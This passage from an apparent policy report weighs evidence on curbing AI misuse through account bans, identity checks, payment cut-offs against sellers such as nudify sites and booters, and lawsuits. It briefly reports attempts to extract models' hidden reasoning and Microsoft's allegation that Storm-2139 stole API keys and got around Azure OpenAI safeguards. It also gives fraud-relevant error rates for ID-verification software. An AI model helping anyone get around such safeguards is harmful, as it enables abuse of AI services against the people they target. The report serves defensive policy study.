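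Even a low error rate would affect many people at this scale. If OpenAI banned 20,000 accounts in a week and 1 percent of the bans were wrong, it would close 200 lawful accounts. OpenAI has not published its actual error rate, so nobody outside the company can compare the harm to lawful customers with the misuse the bans prevented.

### What the published cases leave out

Companies decide which investigations to publish, and the ones they choose are unlikely to be typical. A large campaign by a foreign rival is more newsworthy than a fraudster with two accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a stake in the policies that follow. Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips, and 新智元 reports that OpenAI has called on Congress to strengthen such controls. This gives them a reason to publish cases that support their position, though it doesn't make their evidence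 false.

The missing cases could make payment data look less or more useful than it is. A company that found a network through a shared card might leave the card out of its report to avoid warning others. Anthropic may therefore have used payment data against Moonshot and MiniMax without mentioning it. But a company that searches for shared cards will mostly find actors who reuse cards and miss those who use a different card for each account, which will make the method look more reliable than it is.

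No AI company appears to have published a before-and-after comparison of its identity or payment checks. The nearest figure from OpenAI concerns a different defence, against attempts to extract hidden reasoning. In the company's own tests, which used six AI models as attackers, these attempts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

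That is a large improvement, and it did not require knowing who the attackers were. If it holds up outside the laboratory, it may do more against this form of distillation than any check on customers, because even 20,000 accounts are of little use to a distiller if the model doesn't reveal its reasoning to any of them. It wouldn't stop a distiller from collecting the model's ordinary answers, and it doesn't address fraud.

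OpenAI could make a similar comparison for its card limit by reporting how many accounts the average network had before and after 2 November, how many banned actors returned, and how many lawful customers the limit stopped. But other measures could also explain any change. OpenAI carried out mass bans in the same month, and new usage policies that require approval for resellers took effect on 20 November. To isolate the effect of the limit, OpenAI would have needed to introduce it for some randomly chosen customers before the rest.

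### Sharing evidence between companies

An actor who uses several AI companies may look unimportant to each of them. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that the Chinese companies divide their work among providers for this reason, and switch automatically to another provider when one blocks them. The agencies recommend that AI companies, cloud platforms and aggregators compare what they see.

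Some AI companies already share information about misuse. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and information from partners supported some of its attributions in February. OpenAI shared information about the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety and security, partly because other companies' models had the same weakness.

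Neither company describes sharing payment data. Sharing it might be difficult because the code Stripe gives each card appears to differ between merchants. AI companies are also unsure how far competition law lets them work together on security, according to Just Security.

A bill introduced in July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would let AI companies and other groups share more information about security threats and coordinate their responses. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) presents it as a response to distillation by foreign adversaries and other national security risks. The bill could help with linking if companies share records that can be compared.

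Another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would direct the Commerce Secretary to set up a system for identifying, publicising and punishing foreign organisations that distil American models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 after a session on 22 April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* by IAPS, the think tank that proposed differential access. Before punishing an organisation, the government would have to establish firmly that it was responsible, which would take better evidence than a shared payment card.

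The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill from October 2026, takes a milder approach. Johnson reports that it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The agency would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. The bill would also create a forum for government and industry to develop standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

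The bill covers organisations headquartered in the four countries and those directed by companies based there. An AI company that sees only a proxy's payment card may not know whether it is dealing with one of these organisations. Guidance on spotting coordinated accounts would still be useful, because a company can close a network of them without knowing which country the customers are in.

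## Experiments that test identity checks

The best evidence on whether identity checks work comes from outside the AI industry. Political scientists have posed as customers to see whether businesses ask them to identify themselves. The US government has tested how well software can tell real identity documents and faces from false ones.

### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has a legal identity and can hold a bank account but does no business of its own. Most are lawful. Financial Action Task Force rules require governments to be able to find the person who controls a shell company. In practice, this depends on whether the firm that sets up the company asks for the owner's identity documents.

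In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms checked customers' identities. Around 2010 and 2011, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, posing as 21 invented consultants. Each consultant wanted to set up a company to limit his taxes and liability, stressed confidentiality, and in most versions of the email asked which documents he would need.

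The researchers randomly varied the customer's profile so that differences in the answers would reflect the profile rather than the kind of firm that received it. The low-risk customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. A second came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. A third was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia with Muslim charities, which international guidelines treat as a sign of possible terrorist financing.

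The table gives the results for the international sample, which included only 63 American firms.

| Firm's answer | Low-risk customer (1,118 emails) | Corruption risk (429) | Terrorist-financing risk (425) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 44.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| Refused | 11.1% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| Asked for a certified copy of photo ID | 18.9% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| Asked for weaker identification | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.1% |
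| Offered a company with no identification | 8.7% | 8.9% | 5.4% |

Riskier customers received fewer replies, probably because some firms screened them out by not answering. But the firms that did reply were hardly any stricter with them. Firms asked for certified identification in 34 percent of replies to the low-risk customer, 33 percent of replies to the corruption profile, and 37 percent of replies to the terrorism profile. The customer who worked in Uzbek procurement was also as likely as a Norwegian customer to be offered an untraceable company.

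Most of the failures to reply had nothing to do with risk. The researchers later asked firms that had answered none of their emails whether they were still in business. Of the international firms, 91 percent ignored this harmless question too.

Findley and colleagues also calculated that a customer would have to approach 12 firms, on average, in the international sample as a whole to get an offer that required no identification, and 18.5 firms when using the terrorism profile. Using the average of 12, and if each firm's answer is independent of the others, eight emails give about an even chance of at least one such offer. Sending them takes almost no effort, so a rule that most firms follow may hardly inconvenience someone willing to shop around.

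The rule worked much better in some places than in others. To find a firm that would offer a company without identification, a customer would have to approach about 25 firms in tax havens, but only eight in rich countries. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. In the separate sample of 1,722 American firms, 41.5 percent of those that replied asked for no documents. The United States did not license these firms, while several countries that regulated them had near-perfect records. This is some of the best evidence that businesses can carry out identity checks consistently, although countries that regulate well may also differ in other ways.

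*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the results with each country's financial transparency laws. Firms tended to be stricter in countries with stricter laws, but the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation between countries. The United States was the clearest case of a large country whose firms did much worse than its laws would suggest.

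Some of the emails tested ways to change the firms' behaviour. Telling firms about the international rule had no clear effect, which suggests that ignorance was not the main problem. Mentioning possible penalties under the international rules did not significantly reduce offers without identification. But in the American sample, mentioning enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, cut such offers from 11.1 to 7.6 percent of emails. Firms may have taken this threat more seriously because they knew the agency could act on it. When customers offered to pay extra for confidentiality, the share of international firms asking for certified identification fell from 18.9 to 14.2 percent.

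The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. Offers that required no identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent, and requests for certified identification fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Findley and colleagues are cautious about the comparison because the two rounds used different lists of firms. Still, the comparison gives no sign that a decade of new transparency rules had made anonymous companies harder to buy.

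### Asking banks for an account

Banks have much stronger reasons than these firms to check their customers, because regulators supervise banks and have fined some of them billions of dollars. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) reports a similar experiment on about 5,000 banks, run to see whether they do better. The researchers sent 15,563 emails, roughly three to each bank, three months apart.

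This time the researchers used real customers. They set up companies in several countries, and assistants, using their own names, emailed banks on the companies' behalf. Each email asked to open an account and asked which documents the bank would need. The emails contained no false information, though they did not mention that they were part of a study.

The baseline companies came from Australia and New Zealand. Others came from tax havens (the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles), from countries with a reputation for corruption (Bangladesh and Papua New Guinea) and from Pakistan, which represented the risk of terrorist financing. Some emails included an extra sentence, for example that the owner would not reveal his identity. The researchers also randomly set the company's stated amount of business at $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

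Banks replied to 22.7 percent of the emails. They refused Pakistani customers and those who demanded secrecy more often, but most other differences in risk had little effect on whether a bank refused or asked for the owner's identification. Banks seemed to simply accept or reject customers, although under the rules they should examine risky customers more closely. Before the results were known, 116 scholars of international political economy predicted that banks would respond much more strongly to risk than they did.

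A company with sixty times as much business got no better treatment from banks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they overlook risk when a customer is profitable. Findley and colleagues think that large organisations follow standard procedures that leave little room for judging individual customers. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), the published version of the study, describes banks as distinguishing "only marginally" between high and low risk, if at all.

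The experiment tested a bank's first response to an email, so it may make banks look laxer than they are. A bank might ask more questions before it opens the account or after it sees the first transactions. Still, a review by the British regulator found in 2011 that a third of banks did not establish who really owned corporate accounts even when the risk of money laundering was very high, according to *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2020). Some banks justified skipping the extra checks by saying that the customers were "very nice".

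In about a third of the replies that asked for identification, banks and other firms did not specify that the document had to belong to the company's owner, so the passport of the assistant who wrote the email might have been enough. Many shell companies have a nominee, a professional stand-in who may act as director of hundreds of companies without knowing who owns them. A bank could therefore verify a nominee's passport without learning who controls the company.

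### Testing documents and faces

OpenAI and Anthropic request documents automatically, so they are less likely than a busy bank employee to forget to ask. The software's ability to recognise a false document or an impostor matters more. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested products from several vendors in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. It separately tested checking that a document is genuine, matching a selfie to the photograph on it, and confirming that the selfie shows a live person.

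The document checks did worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that DHS tested seven systems with genuine documents from Maryland and California and with fakes from a government laboratory. Only two systems met the department's minimum standard for catching fakes. One of those had too many technical failures, so only one system met every minimum.

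DHS did not name the vendors, but Microblink says it was the one that passed, and it has published its figures. The table compares them with the figures for two of the other systems.

| System | Genuine documents rejected | False documents accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 3.15% | 0.88% |
| System 5 | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| System 4 | Over 97% | Over 10% |

System 4 was more likely to accept a fake document than a genuine one. The other two systems show a trade-off between stopping fakes and accepting honest customers. Suppose an AI company checks 100,000 customers, of whom 100 submit false documents. At Microblink's error rates, it would stop 99 of the 100 but turn away about 3,150 honest customers. With system 5, it would stop only 86 but turn away about 600 honest customers.

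Retries also help attackers. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a false document would need about seven attempts on average to get past system 5 and about 114 to get past Microblink. A company can limit attempts and look for repeated failures, but these measures would do far less to stop attackers with system 5, because many would succeed early. Anthropic allows several attempts, which helps honest users with blurred photographs but is safer with a system that rarely accepts a fake.

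These rates may not hold for AI companies' customers, who submit passports and identity cards from many countries. In an earlier DHS demonstration, accuracy depended on the document's type, the state that issued it and the phone that took the picture, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. The department withheld the exact error rates for documents to avoid helping fraudsters, but an official called them "quite large".

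Face matching was much more accurate, at least among the better products. DHS tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten met all the minimum standards and five met stricter goals. Paravision's system, one of the best, wrongly rejected fewer than 0.08 percent of honest users, while three of the 16 systems rejected more than half.

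For the median system, the rate of false matches was 11 times higher when the impostor resembled the document's owner demographically, and only seven of the 16 systems kept that rate acceptably low. Shufti, another of the leading vendors, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons. An AI company that cares about deliberate fraud should ask vendors how often their systems accept similar-looking impostors, because an average over random pairs of people understates the risk.

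The third step, liveness detection, is meant to catch someone who shows the camera a picture or other imitation of a face. Active systems require the user to do something, while passive ones only analyse the image. DHS tested six active and 12 passive systems, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The table gives results for three of the best.

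| System | Honest users rejected | Attacks accepted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | Under 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia Public Security (active) | 4.8% | 3.3% | 23 seconds |
| Active system 2 | About 6% | 0% | Not reported |

Paravision's was the only passive system of the 12 to meet the minimum standard for stopping attacks. The average product was therefore much weaker than the table suggests. DHS also kept most vendors anonymous, so the results do not show how well Persona, which checks identities for OpenAI and Anthropic, would have done.

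A service that combined Microblink's document check with Paravision's two face checks would reject at most about 3.7 percent of honest users if the errors were unrelated, nearly all by the document check. The document check is also the weak point for security, because face matching can catch someone who uses another person's genuine document but does little to catch someone who uses a false one.

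Biometric Update's accounts of the three tests give no separate error rates for AI-generated documents or faces. This is a serious gap for AI companies because some of their customers are unusually good at making convincing images. Without such rates, the 2025 results are better evidence of how vendors differ than of how well a good system would detect the latest fakes.

### From banks to AI services

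Banks can face large fines for failing to check their customers, but AI companies mostly can't. Many banks did these checks poorly even under that threat, so AI companies might do worse. However, AI companies have other reasons to check. Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop rivals from copying their models, and Anthropic has reason to avoid another shutdown like the one in June. AI companies can also judge risk from a customer's requests, which are a much better guide than the country where the customer is registered.

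The small firms that sell shell companies more closely resemble resellers of model access and small cloud providers. They are numerous and lightly regulated, and a customer refused by one can try another. Strict checks at OpenAI would then, like strict checks in Jersey, send some misuse actors to less careful sellers. A rule that covered every seller would do more, but the American firms' reaction to the tax authority suggests that an authority with real power would have to enforce it.

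The field experiments measured how often firms asked for documents, and the DHS tests measured how often software recognised false ones. Neither measured whether a request for a passport deters people trying to misuse a service. They also did not measure the price of a borrowed identity, which an AI company would need to know to work out how much a check adds to the cost of replacing a closed account.

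Better software won't stop stand-ins, because someone who agrees to verify an account for a misuse actor passes even a check that works correctly: the document is genuine, the face matches and the person is alive. For companies, OpenAI could require the name of the beneficial owner and evidence that this person controls the business, which many of the banks in the experiment didn't ask for.

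## Measurements of cutting sellers off from card payments

Identity checks apply to people who buy AI services. Sellers of abusive services need to get paid, and a payment company can cut off their payments without knowing who they are. Researchers have measured what happened when payment companies acted against sellers of unlicensed medicines, counterfeit software and online attacks. For nudify services, the closest equivalent in AI, researchers have mostly estimated traffic and income, and there is little evidence on the effects of cutting off payments.

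### Why merchant accounts are hard to replace

A seller who takes cards has a merchant account with an acquiring bank. Because the bank is liable if the seller disappears, it treats some kinds of business as high-risk. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that an ordinary shop might pay less than 2 percent of each sale for card processing, while a high-risk seller might pay 10 percent or more. The bank or its agent also commonly holds back a tenth of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover later disputes and fines.

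This reserve makes losing an account expensive. A seller with card sales of $500,000 a month and a 10 percent holdback lasting 180 days would have about $300,000 in reserve at any time. If the bank closes the account because of a complaint, the seller may lose the entire reserve and then spend weeks looking for another bank. By comparison, a seller can replace a suspended web address in minutes for a few dollars.

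Web hosting is also usually cheap to replace, though not always. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind AI-generated intimate images, reports that MrDeepFakes, a deepfake pornography site with more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off and the site lost its data.

Card networks forbid merchants from selling goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2012), a security news site, a network that receives a complaint warns the merchant's bank about the complaint and possible fines. The bank investigates and can contest the complaint. Otherwise, it must prevent further sales of that kind or pay escalating fines. The person complaining generally has to buy something from the seller first, because the purchase record shows which bank received the money.

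### Medicines and software sold through spam

In 2011, McCoy and co-authors looked for weak points in the business of shops that advertised through spam email. They traced 76 card purchases of medicines, replica goods and software to 13 acquiring banks. Just three banks served the shops behind more than 95 percent of the spam. That is a share of emails, not sales, so a shop that advertised heavily but sold little would account for a large part of it. The study suggested where payment companies could intervene, but did not test whether doing so would work.

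In June of that year, Visa tightened its rules on high-risk merchants, and from November brand owners made targeted complaints about sellers' merchant accounts. This allowed McCoy and colleagues to test the effects on 40 "affiliate programmes", 25 selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software. These programmes supply the goods, handle the payments and pay independent advertisers a commission for bringing in customers. Over about two years, the researchers tried to buy from them 676 times and succeeded 429 times. They combined the results with records of roughly 170 complaints.

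All but a few of the accounts named in complaints went out of use within 30 days. But a programme could lose an account and stay in business, so the researchers checked what happened when they next tried to buy from it. The table compares accounts that went out of use after a complaint with those that did so for other reasons.

| Next purchase from the same programme | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
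|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints forced most programmes to change banks, which was costly. They made software sellers, but not medicine sellers, more likely to lose card payments altogether, although the 38 percent for software represents only six accounts.

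McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. One large software company complained about all the software programmes and pursued each new account they opened, so a bank that accepted one of them could expect trouble within weeks. In late November 2011 a programme called OEMPay told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for counterfeit software. Complaints about medicines were less comprehensive, and medicine sellers were more numerous and made more money.

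The researchers stopped buying from the software sellers in mid-2012, about eight months after the campaign began, and did not follow them further. Some sellers were still trying to take cards then, including through American banks, and the trade may have recovered later.

The medicine sellers mostly moved their accounts abroad. In early 2011 they relied on banks in Azerbaijan and Latvia. Many then moved to Mauritius and Georgia, and some later moved to China. They also became less honest about what they sold. The share of medicine payments with the wrong business category rose from about 10 percent in 2010 to close to 70 percent in the last two months of the study. A few programmes tried bank transfers or cash on delivery. Some software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, reportedly without success.

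The complaints did not cause every lost account, because a Latvian bank that handled payments for software sellers got into serious trouble in the same month as the complaints began. Some shops that looked closed to the researchers may also still have been serving real customers, because some sellers learned to recognise investigators and refuse their orders. This problem grew as rogue payment processors built systems to filter out test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators, which McCoy describes in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*.

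The sellers also lost business because of the filtering. When one medicine programme began asking new customers for photo ID, an advertiser complained that only about 10 percent of his orders were going through. This is one person's account, but it is a rare hint of how buyers of illicit goods react to an identity check.

### PayPal and attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website with traffic so that ordinary visitors can't reach it. Services known as booters sell these attacks by subscription, and in 2014 most of them took payment mainly through PayPal. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) covers 60 booters that accepted PayPal. Researchers monitored their payment accounts for about six weeks, then began reporting them to PayPal, which investigated and froze the accounts, along with any money inside. The results cover 23 booters that had been able to take PayPal payments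 at least half the time before the reports began.

| Measure | Before PayPal acted | After PayPal acted |
|---|---|---|
| Average life of a PayPal account | 7.8 days | 3.1 days |
| Share of booters able to take PayPal | 70–80% | Fell to about 10%, then varied between 10% and 30% |
| PayPal unavailable | 20% | 63% |

Seven of the 23 booters shut down during the study. Most of the others switched to alternatives such as Bitcoin, but many also kept opening new PayPal accounts even though PayPal kept freezing them. The researchers took this as a sign that the alternatives brought in fewer customers, since the booters would otherwise have had little reason to keep risking money in PayPal accounts.

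Subscription figures support this interpretation. At one booter that accepted only Bitcoin, under 2 percent of registered users bought a subscription, compared with 15 and 23 percent at two booters that accepted PayPal. The three services may have differed in other ways that affected sales.

The study had no comparison group, and booters often close for other reasons, so PayPal may not have caused all seven closures. The researchers followed the booters for only about seven weeks after PayPal acted. Someone also had to find and report new accounts throughout that time.

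In 2016 someone hacked vDOS, one of the most successful booters, and leaked its customer and attack records, which provide better evidence on the longer term. Brunt, Pandey and McCoy used the records in *Booted* to study the service, which had earned over $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks. According to *Undermining Cybercrime*, by Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, the records run from July 2014 to July 2016, so they cover about a year on either side of the PayPal action that affected vDOS.

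KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reports that by August 2015, vDOS's monthly PayPal income had fallen by $12,458, or 44 percent. A $6,360 rise in Bitcoin income replaced about half of the loss. vDOS then found other companies to process cards for it, but these usually dropped it too. Income from them fell from $18,167 in September 2015 to $1,700 the following June, and by July 2016 vDOS was taking only Bitcoin. Its total income had roughly halved, from a peak of over $42,000 a month to just over $20,000. Most customers who had relied on PayPal never returned.

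vDOS kept losing its replacements, so the loss of income lasted about a year and grew over that time. But the loss didn't close the business, which had very low running costs. vDOS shut down in September 2016, when its two alleged operators were arrested in Israel.

A nudify site might survive in the same way. The imaginary site described earlier has sales of $40,000 a month and costs of $10,000. If losing card payments halved its sales, as happened at vDOS, it would still make a profit of $10,000 a month.

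Unusually, the vDOS records also include a measure of harm. The number of attacks fell from a peak of just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000, a drop of about 40 percent. Some attack data was missing, and the researchers describe the drop as a correlation. Customers who left vDOS may also have bought attacks from another booter, so victims overall may have benefited less than the vDOS figures suggest.

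### The money in nudify services

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made what it believes was the first estimate of the nudify industry's income. For *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos reviewed 85 sites by hand in 2025 and collected data about them from several third-party platforms. The sites had about 18.5 million visitors a month and earned up to about $36 million a year. The income estimate excludes sales through the messaging app Telegram, according to Thred's *AI nudify websites are reportedly making millions*.

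The two figures imply income of about 16 cents per monthly visitor. If each paying customer spent $10 a month, about one visitor in 60 would be paying. Halving that proportion would halve an outsider's estimate of the income. The $36 million is therefore a rough indication of scale. It would be a poor baseline for measuring the effect of a payment cut-off, because that effect could easily be smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

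Later counts show that the market was large and had not obviously shrunk. Ten of the most popular sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, identified 181 sites with over 40 million unique visitors a month. The ISD total is not directly comparable with Indicator's because it covers more than twice as many sites.

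Academic researchers examined 20 of the sites in 2024 and found that 19 specialised in undressing women. Their article for USENIX, a computing association, describes products open to anyone with "a few clicks and a credit card", and affiliate schemes that pay commissions of up to 50 percent. The medicine programmes that McCoy and colleagues studied also paid their advertisers commission, typically 40 percent of each sale.

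*(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a March 2026 report by Patane for the research company Graphika, found that about 45,000 X accounts, very likely automated or fake, advertised one prominent nudify service in more than 74,000 posts over 11 months. Many services sell tokens or "gems" that customers spend on images. One claims that its affiliate scheme has generated $2.6 million in profits for affiliates, a figure Patane could not verify. If the claim is true and affiliates received half of each sale, they brought in about $5.2 million in sales. Cutting off payments could reduce advertising as well as sales, because affiliates have no reason to promote a site where customers can't pay.

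Nudify sites take money in several ways. Lakatos found that some used PayPal, Telegram and the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Mercuryo to accept cards, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. ISD found that many sites display the logos of familiar payment companies to reassure customers, but often send the payment through a cryptocurrency intermediary. Some sites and most of the nudify bots on Telegram accept Telegram Stars, a currency that users can buy through Apple's or Google's app store.

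Some sites also disguise what a payment is for. CBS News' *AI "nudify" sites lack transparency, researcher says* reports that Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, found this at Clothoff, one of the most popular sites. PayPal told CBS News that it had banned Clothoff a year earlier and closed related accounts when it found them, but Clothoff often opened new ones. A card network's main advantage is that it can normally see what kind of business is being paid, and disguised payments weaken that advantage.

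PayPal's ban did not drive visitors away from Clothoff, whose main address had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025. The ban may still have reduced Clothoff's income. The site offers a first image free, so its visitor numbers include people who never pay.

Other sellers don't need a merchant account because they sell through a marketplace. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, and found that 82.8 percent offered features that could be used for deepfakes. Three-quarters of these sellers had joined in 2025. Fiverr can see both the listing and the payment, so it can spot abuse more easily than a bank can. But a seller whom Fiverr removes loses only a marketplace account, which is probably much easier to replace than a merchant account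 with a large reserve.

### Pressure on payment companies

On 22 August, 47 State Attorneys General (2025), including those of three US territories, wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple about AI-generated intimate images. They asked each company to describe how it finds and cuts off sellers of these images and the tools that make them. They also asked the companies to commit to doing more, particularly by looking for such sellers instead of waiting for reports.

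The letter was a request, with no deadline or threat of penalties. It relied on the companies' own rules, which typically ban the use of their services for harmful content, and noted that payment companies had withdrawn from other harmful businesses. This approach costs much less than suing nudify operators one at a time, but it leaves the companies to decide how much to do.

None of the six companies appears to have published the description the attorneys general asked for, or the number of nudify sellers it has since cut off. ISD collected its data between December 2025 and March 2026, several months after the letter, and found that card logos often led to cryptocurrency intermediaries. This is consistent with the card companies having closed many direct accounts. But Lakatos had already found sites using intermediaries in July 2025, before the letter, so the sellers may have switched to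 them for other reasons.

Apple and Google seem to have acted against nudify apps in their stores. ISD could easily find such apps in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. This restricts distribution, and ISD does not connect it with the letter. It could still reduce payments if customers had been buying credits inside those apps.

The clearest case of a payment company changing an AI platform's behaviour is Civitai, a site where people share AI image models and the pictures they make with them. Civitai's card processor cut it off in May 2025, and the attorneys general cited this as an example of the action they wanted more of. The same month, Civitai banned models and images that depict real people. It linked the ban to payment companies' demands and to new laws, including the newly signed US Take It Down Act. The processor's pressure probably contributed to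 the ban, but it is hard to say how much.

Civitai had more reason than Clothoff to comply with card processors. Most of its business did not depend on images of real people, so it could drop them and hope to take cards again. A site that sells only fake nudes would have to close to satisfy a card processor, so it has a strong reason to look for another way to get paid. Payment pressure may therefore work better on general platforms that tolerate some abuse than on sites built for it. It can also push general platforms to remove lawful material.

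Even at Civitai, the effect on victims is uncertain. The ban made models of real people harder to find, but anyone who had already downloaded one could keep using it on their own computer.

### Cards, wallets and cryptocurrency

The spam studies date from a time when sellers had few alternatives to cards. Card payments made up over 95 percent of revenue at one large online pharmacy, according to an earlier study that McCoy and colleagues cite. A nudify site can now have its customers buy cryptocurrency by card from an intermediary, which sends the coins to the site. The site has no merchant account to lose, and the card network's records show a purchase from a cryptocurrency company that has many lawful customers.

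Intermediaries that sell cryptocurrency for card payments still need acquiring banks, and they would lose far more than one nudify site's business if those banks dropped them. Telegram Stars depend on Apple and Google in a similar way. Payment companies could therefore put pressure on the intermediaries, as Visa once did on banks in Latvia and Azerbaijan. How well this would work depends on how many intermediaries there are and how quickly a site can switch between them.

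No published study seems to have measured either. Researchers could adapt the 2011 method by buying credits from a sample of nudify sites, recording which company took each payment, and weighting the results by the sites' traffic. A few complaints might disrupt the market if three intermediaries served most of it, but would probably achieve little if 50 did. The purchases would give the industry a small amount of money, but the researchers would not need to make any images.

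Cryptocurrency is also easier to use than it was in 2015, when it replaced about half of the PayPal income that vDOS initially lost, so a nudify site cut off from cards today might keep more of its customers than vDOS did. But some nudify services charge as little as $1 an image, and a customer buying one on impulse may not bother to set up a cryptocurrency wallet. The older studies are good evidence that losing a convenient way to pay reduces sales, but much weaker evidence of how large the reduction would be now.

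Lower sales would not reduce harm by the same amount. Someone who can't pay may use a free trial or an open-weight model, whereas a vDOS customer needed servers that could launch an attack. One image can also do lasting damage if its maker shares it widely, so the number of images sold is a poor measure of how much victims suffer.

Surveys measure how many people are affected, but nobody appears to have checked whether the figures fall after payment companies act against sellers. Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers* cites a survey by Thorn, a child-protection group, in which 6 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had been targeted with deepfake nudes. It also cites a UNICEF estimate that as many as 1.2 million children in 11 countries have been victims of sexual deepfakes.

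Records from the operators of nudify sites would show how many images a site produced before and after it lost card payments. Operator records helped with vDOS, but researchers have those only because someone hacked the service. For nudify sites, payment companies could provide part of the answer by sharing the dates when they closed each account. Independent researchers could compare those dates with changes in the sites' traffic and in reports from victims.

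## Court cases and blockchain tracing

A payment company can cut off a seller without knowing who they are, but a court case usually needs a named defendant. Lawsuits and indictments therefore give some idea of how investigators identify people who misuse AI, and whether payments led to them. These cases show that identification is possible, but not how often it succeeds, because investigations that fail to identify anyone seldom reach court. Many of the claims below are also accusations that no court has tested.

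### Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make images that its rules prohibit. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139 stole the keys, wrote software to get around the safeguards on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and sold access. According to the complaint, the defendants generated thousands of harmful images, some of them fake intimate images of celebrities.

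Microsoft argues that the group stole keys partly to avoid paying for the service. As with other stolen access, the service's payment records would have led to the victims. But customers also paid the group, and those payments might have led to the sellers. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes "providers" who supplied the tools to users, often at several levels of service and price.

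Microsoft has publicly described finding them through other clues. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people, and the court let it seize a website that the group depended on. After the filings became public in January, someone on a discussion board pointed out that a member had leaked his own name on two programming sites, and another post linked to a LinkedIn profile. Suspected members also emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

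According to the complaint, the names came from "investigation and discovery". In discovery, one side in a lawsuit can demand documents, including from outside companies, so Microsoft may have obtained payment records without mentioning them. On the published evidence, though, carelessness and betrayal did more than payment tracing to expose the group.

Microsoft believes the lawsuit had a "powerful deterrent impact". The infighting suggests that members were worried, but some responded by posting the lawyers' personal details online, and Microsoft gives no figures on how many stopped. For one of its claims, Microsoft can seek between $200 and $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts, or $500,000 to $6.25 million in total, though collecting that from someone in Iran would be very difficult.

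Microsoft also identified one suspect in Illinois and another in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the Illinois suspect for the same reason. The named defendants therefore don't include the suspects whom American courts could most easily reach.

By mid-2026, Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases, mentioned seized web domains for Storm-2139 but no arrests or judgment. Among the company's other cases, investigations into a Microsoft-themed phishing service led to arrests in Nigeria in December 2025. In February 2026, an Egyptian court sentenced members of a group that sold phishing kits to two to three years in prison and fines of about $30,000. Living outside the United States protects offenders much less when local authorities are willing to act.

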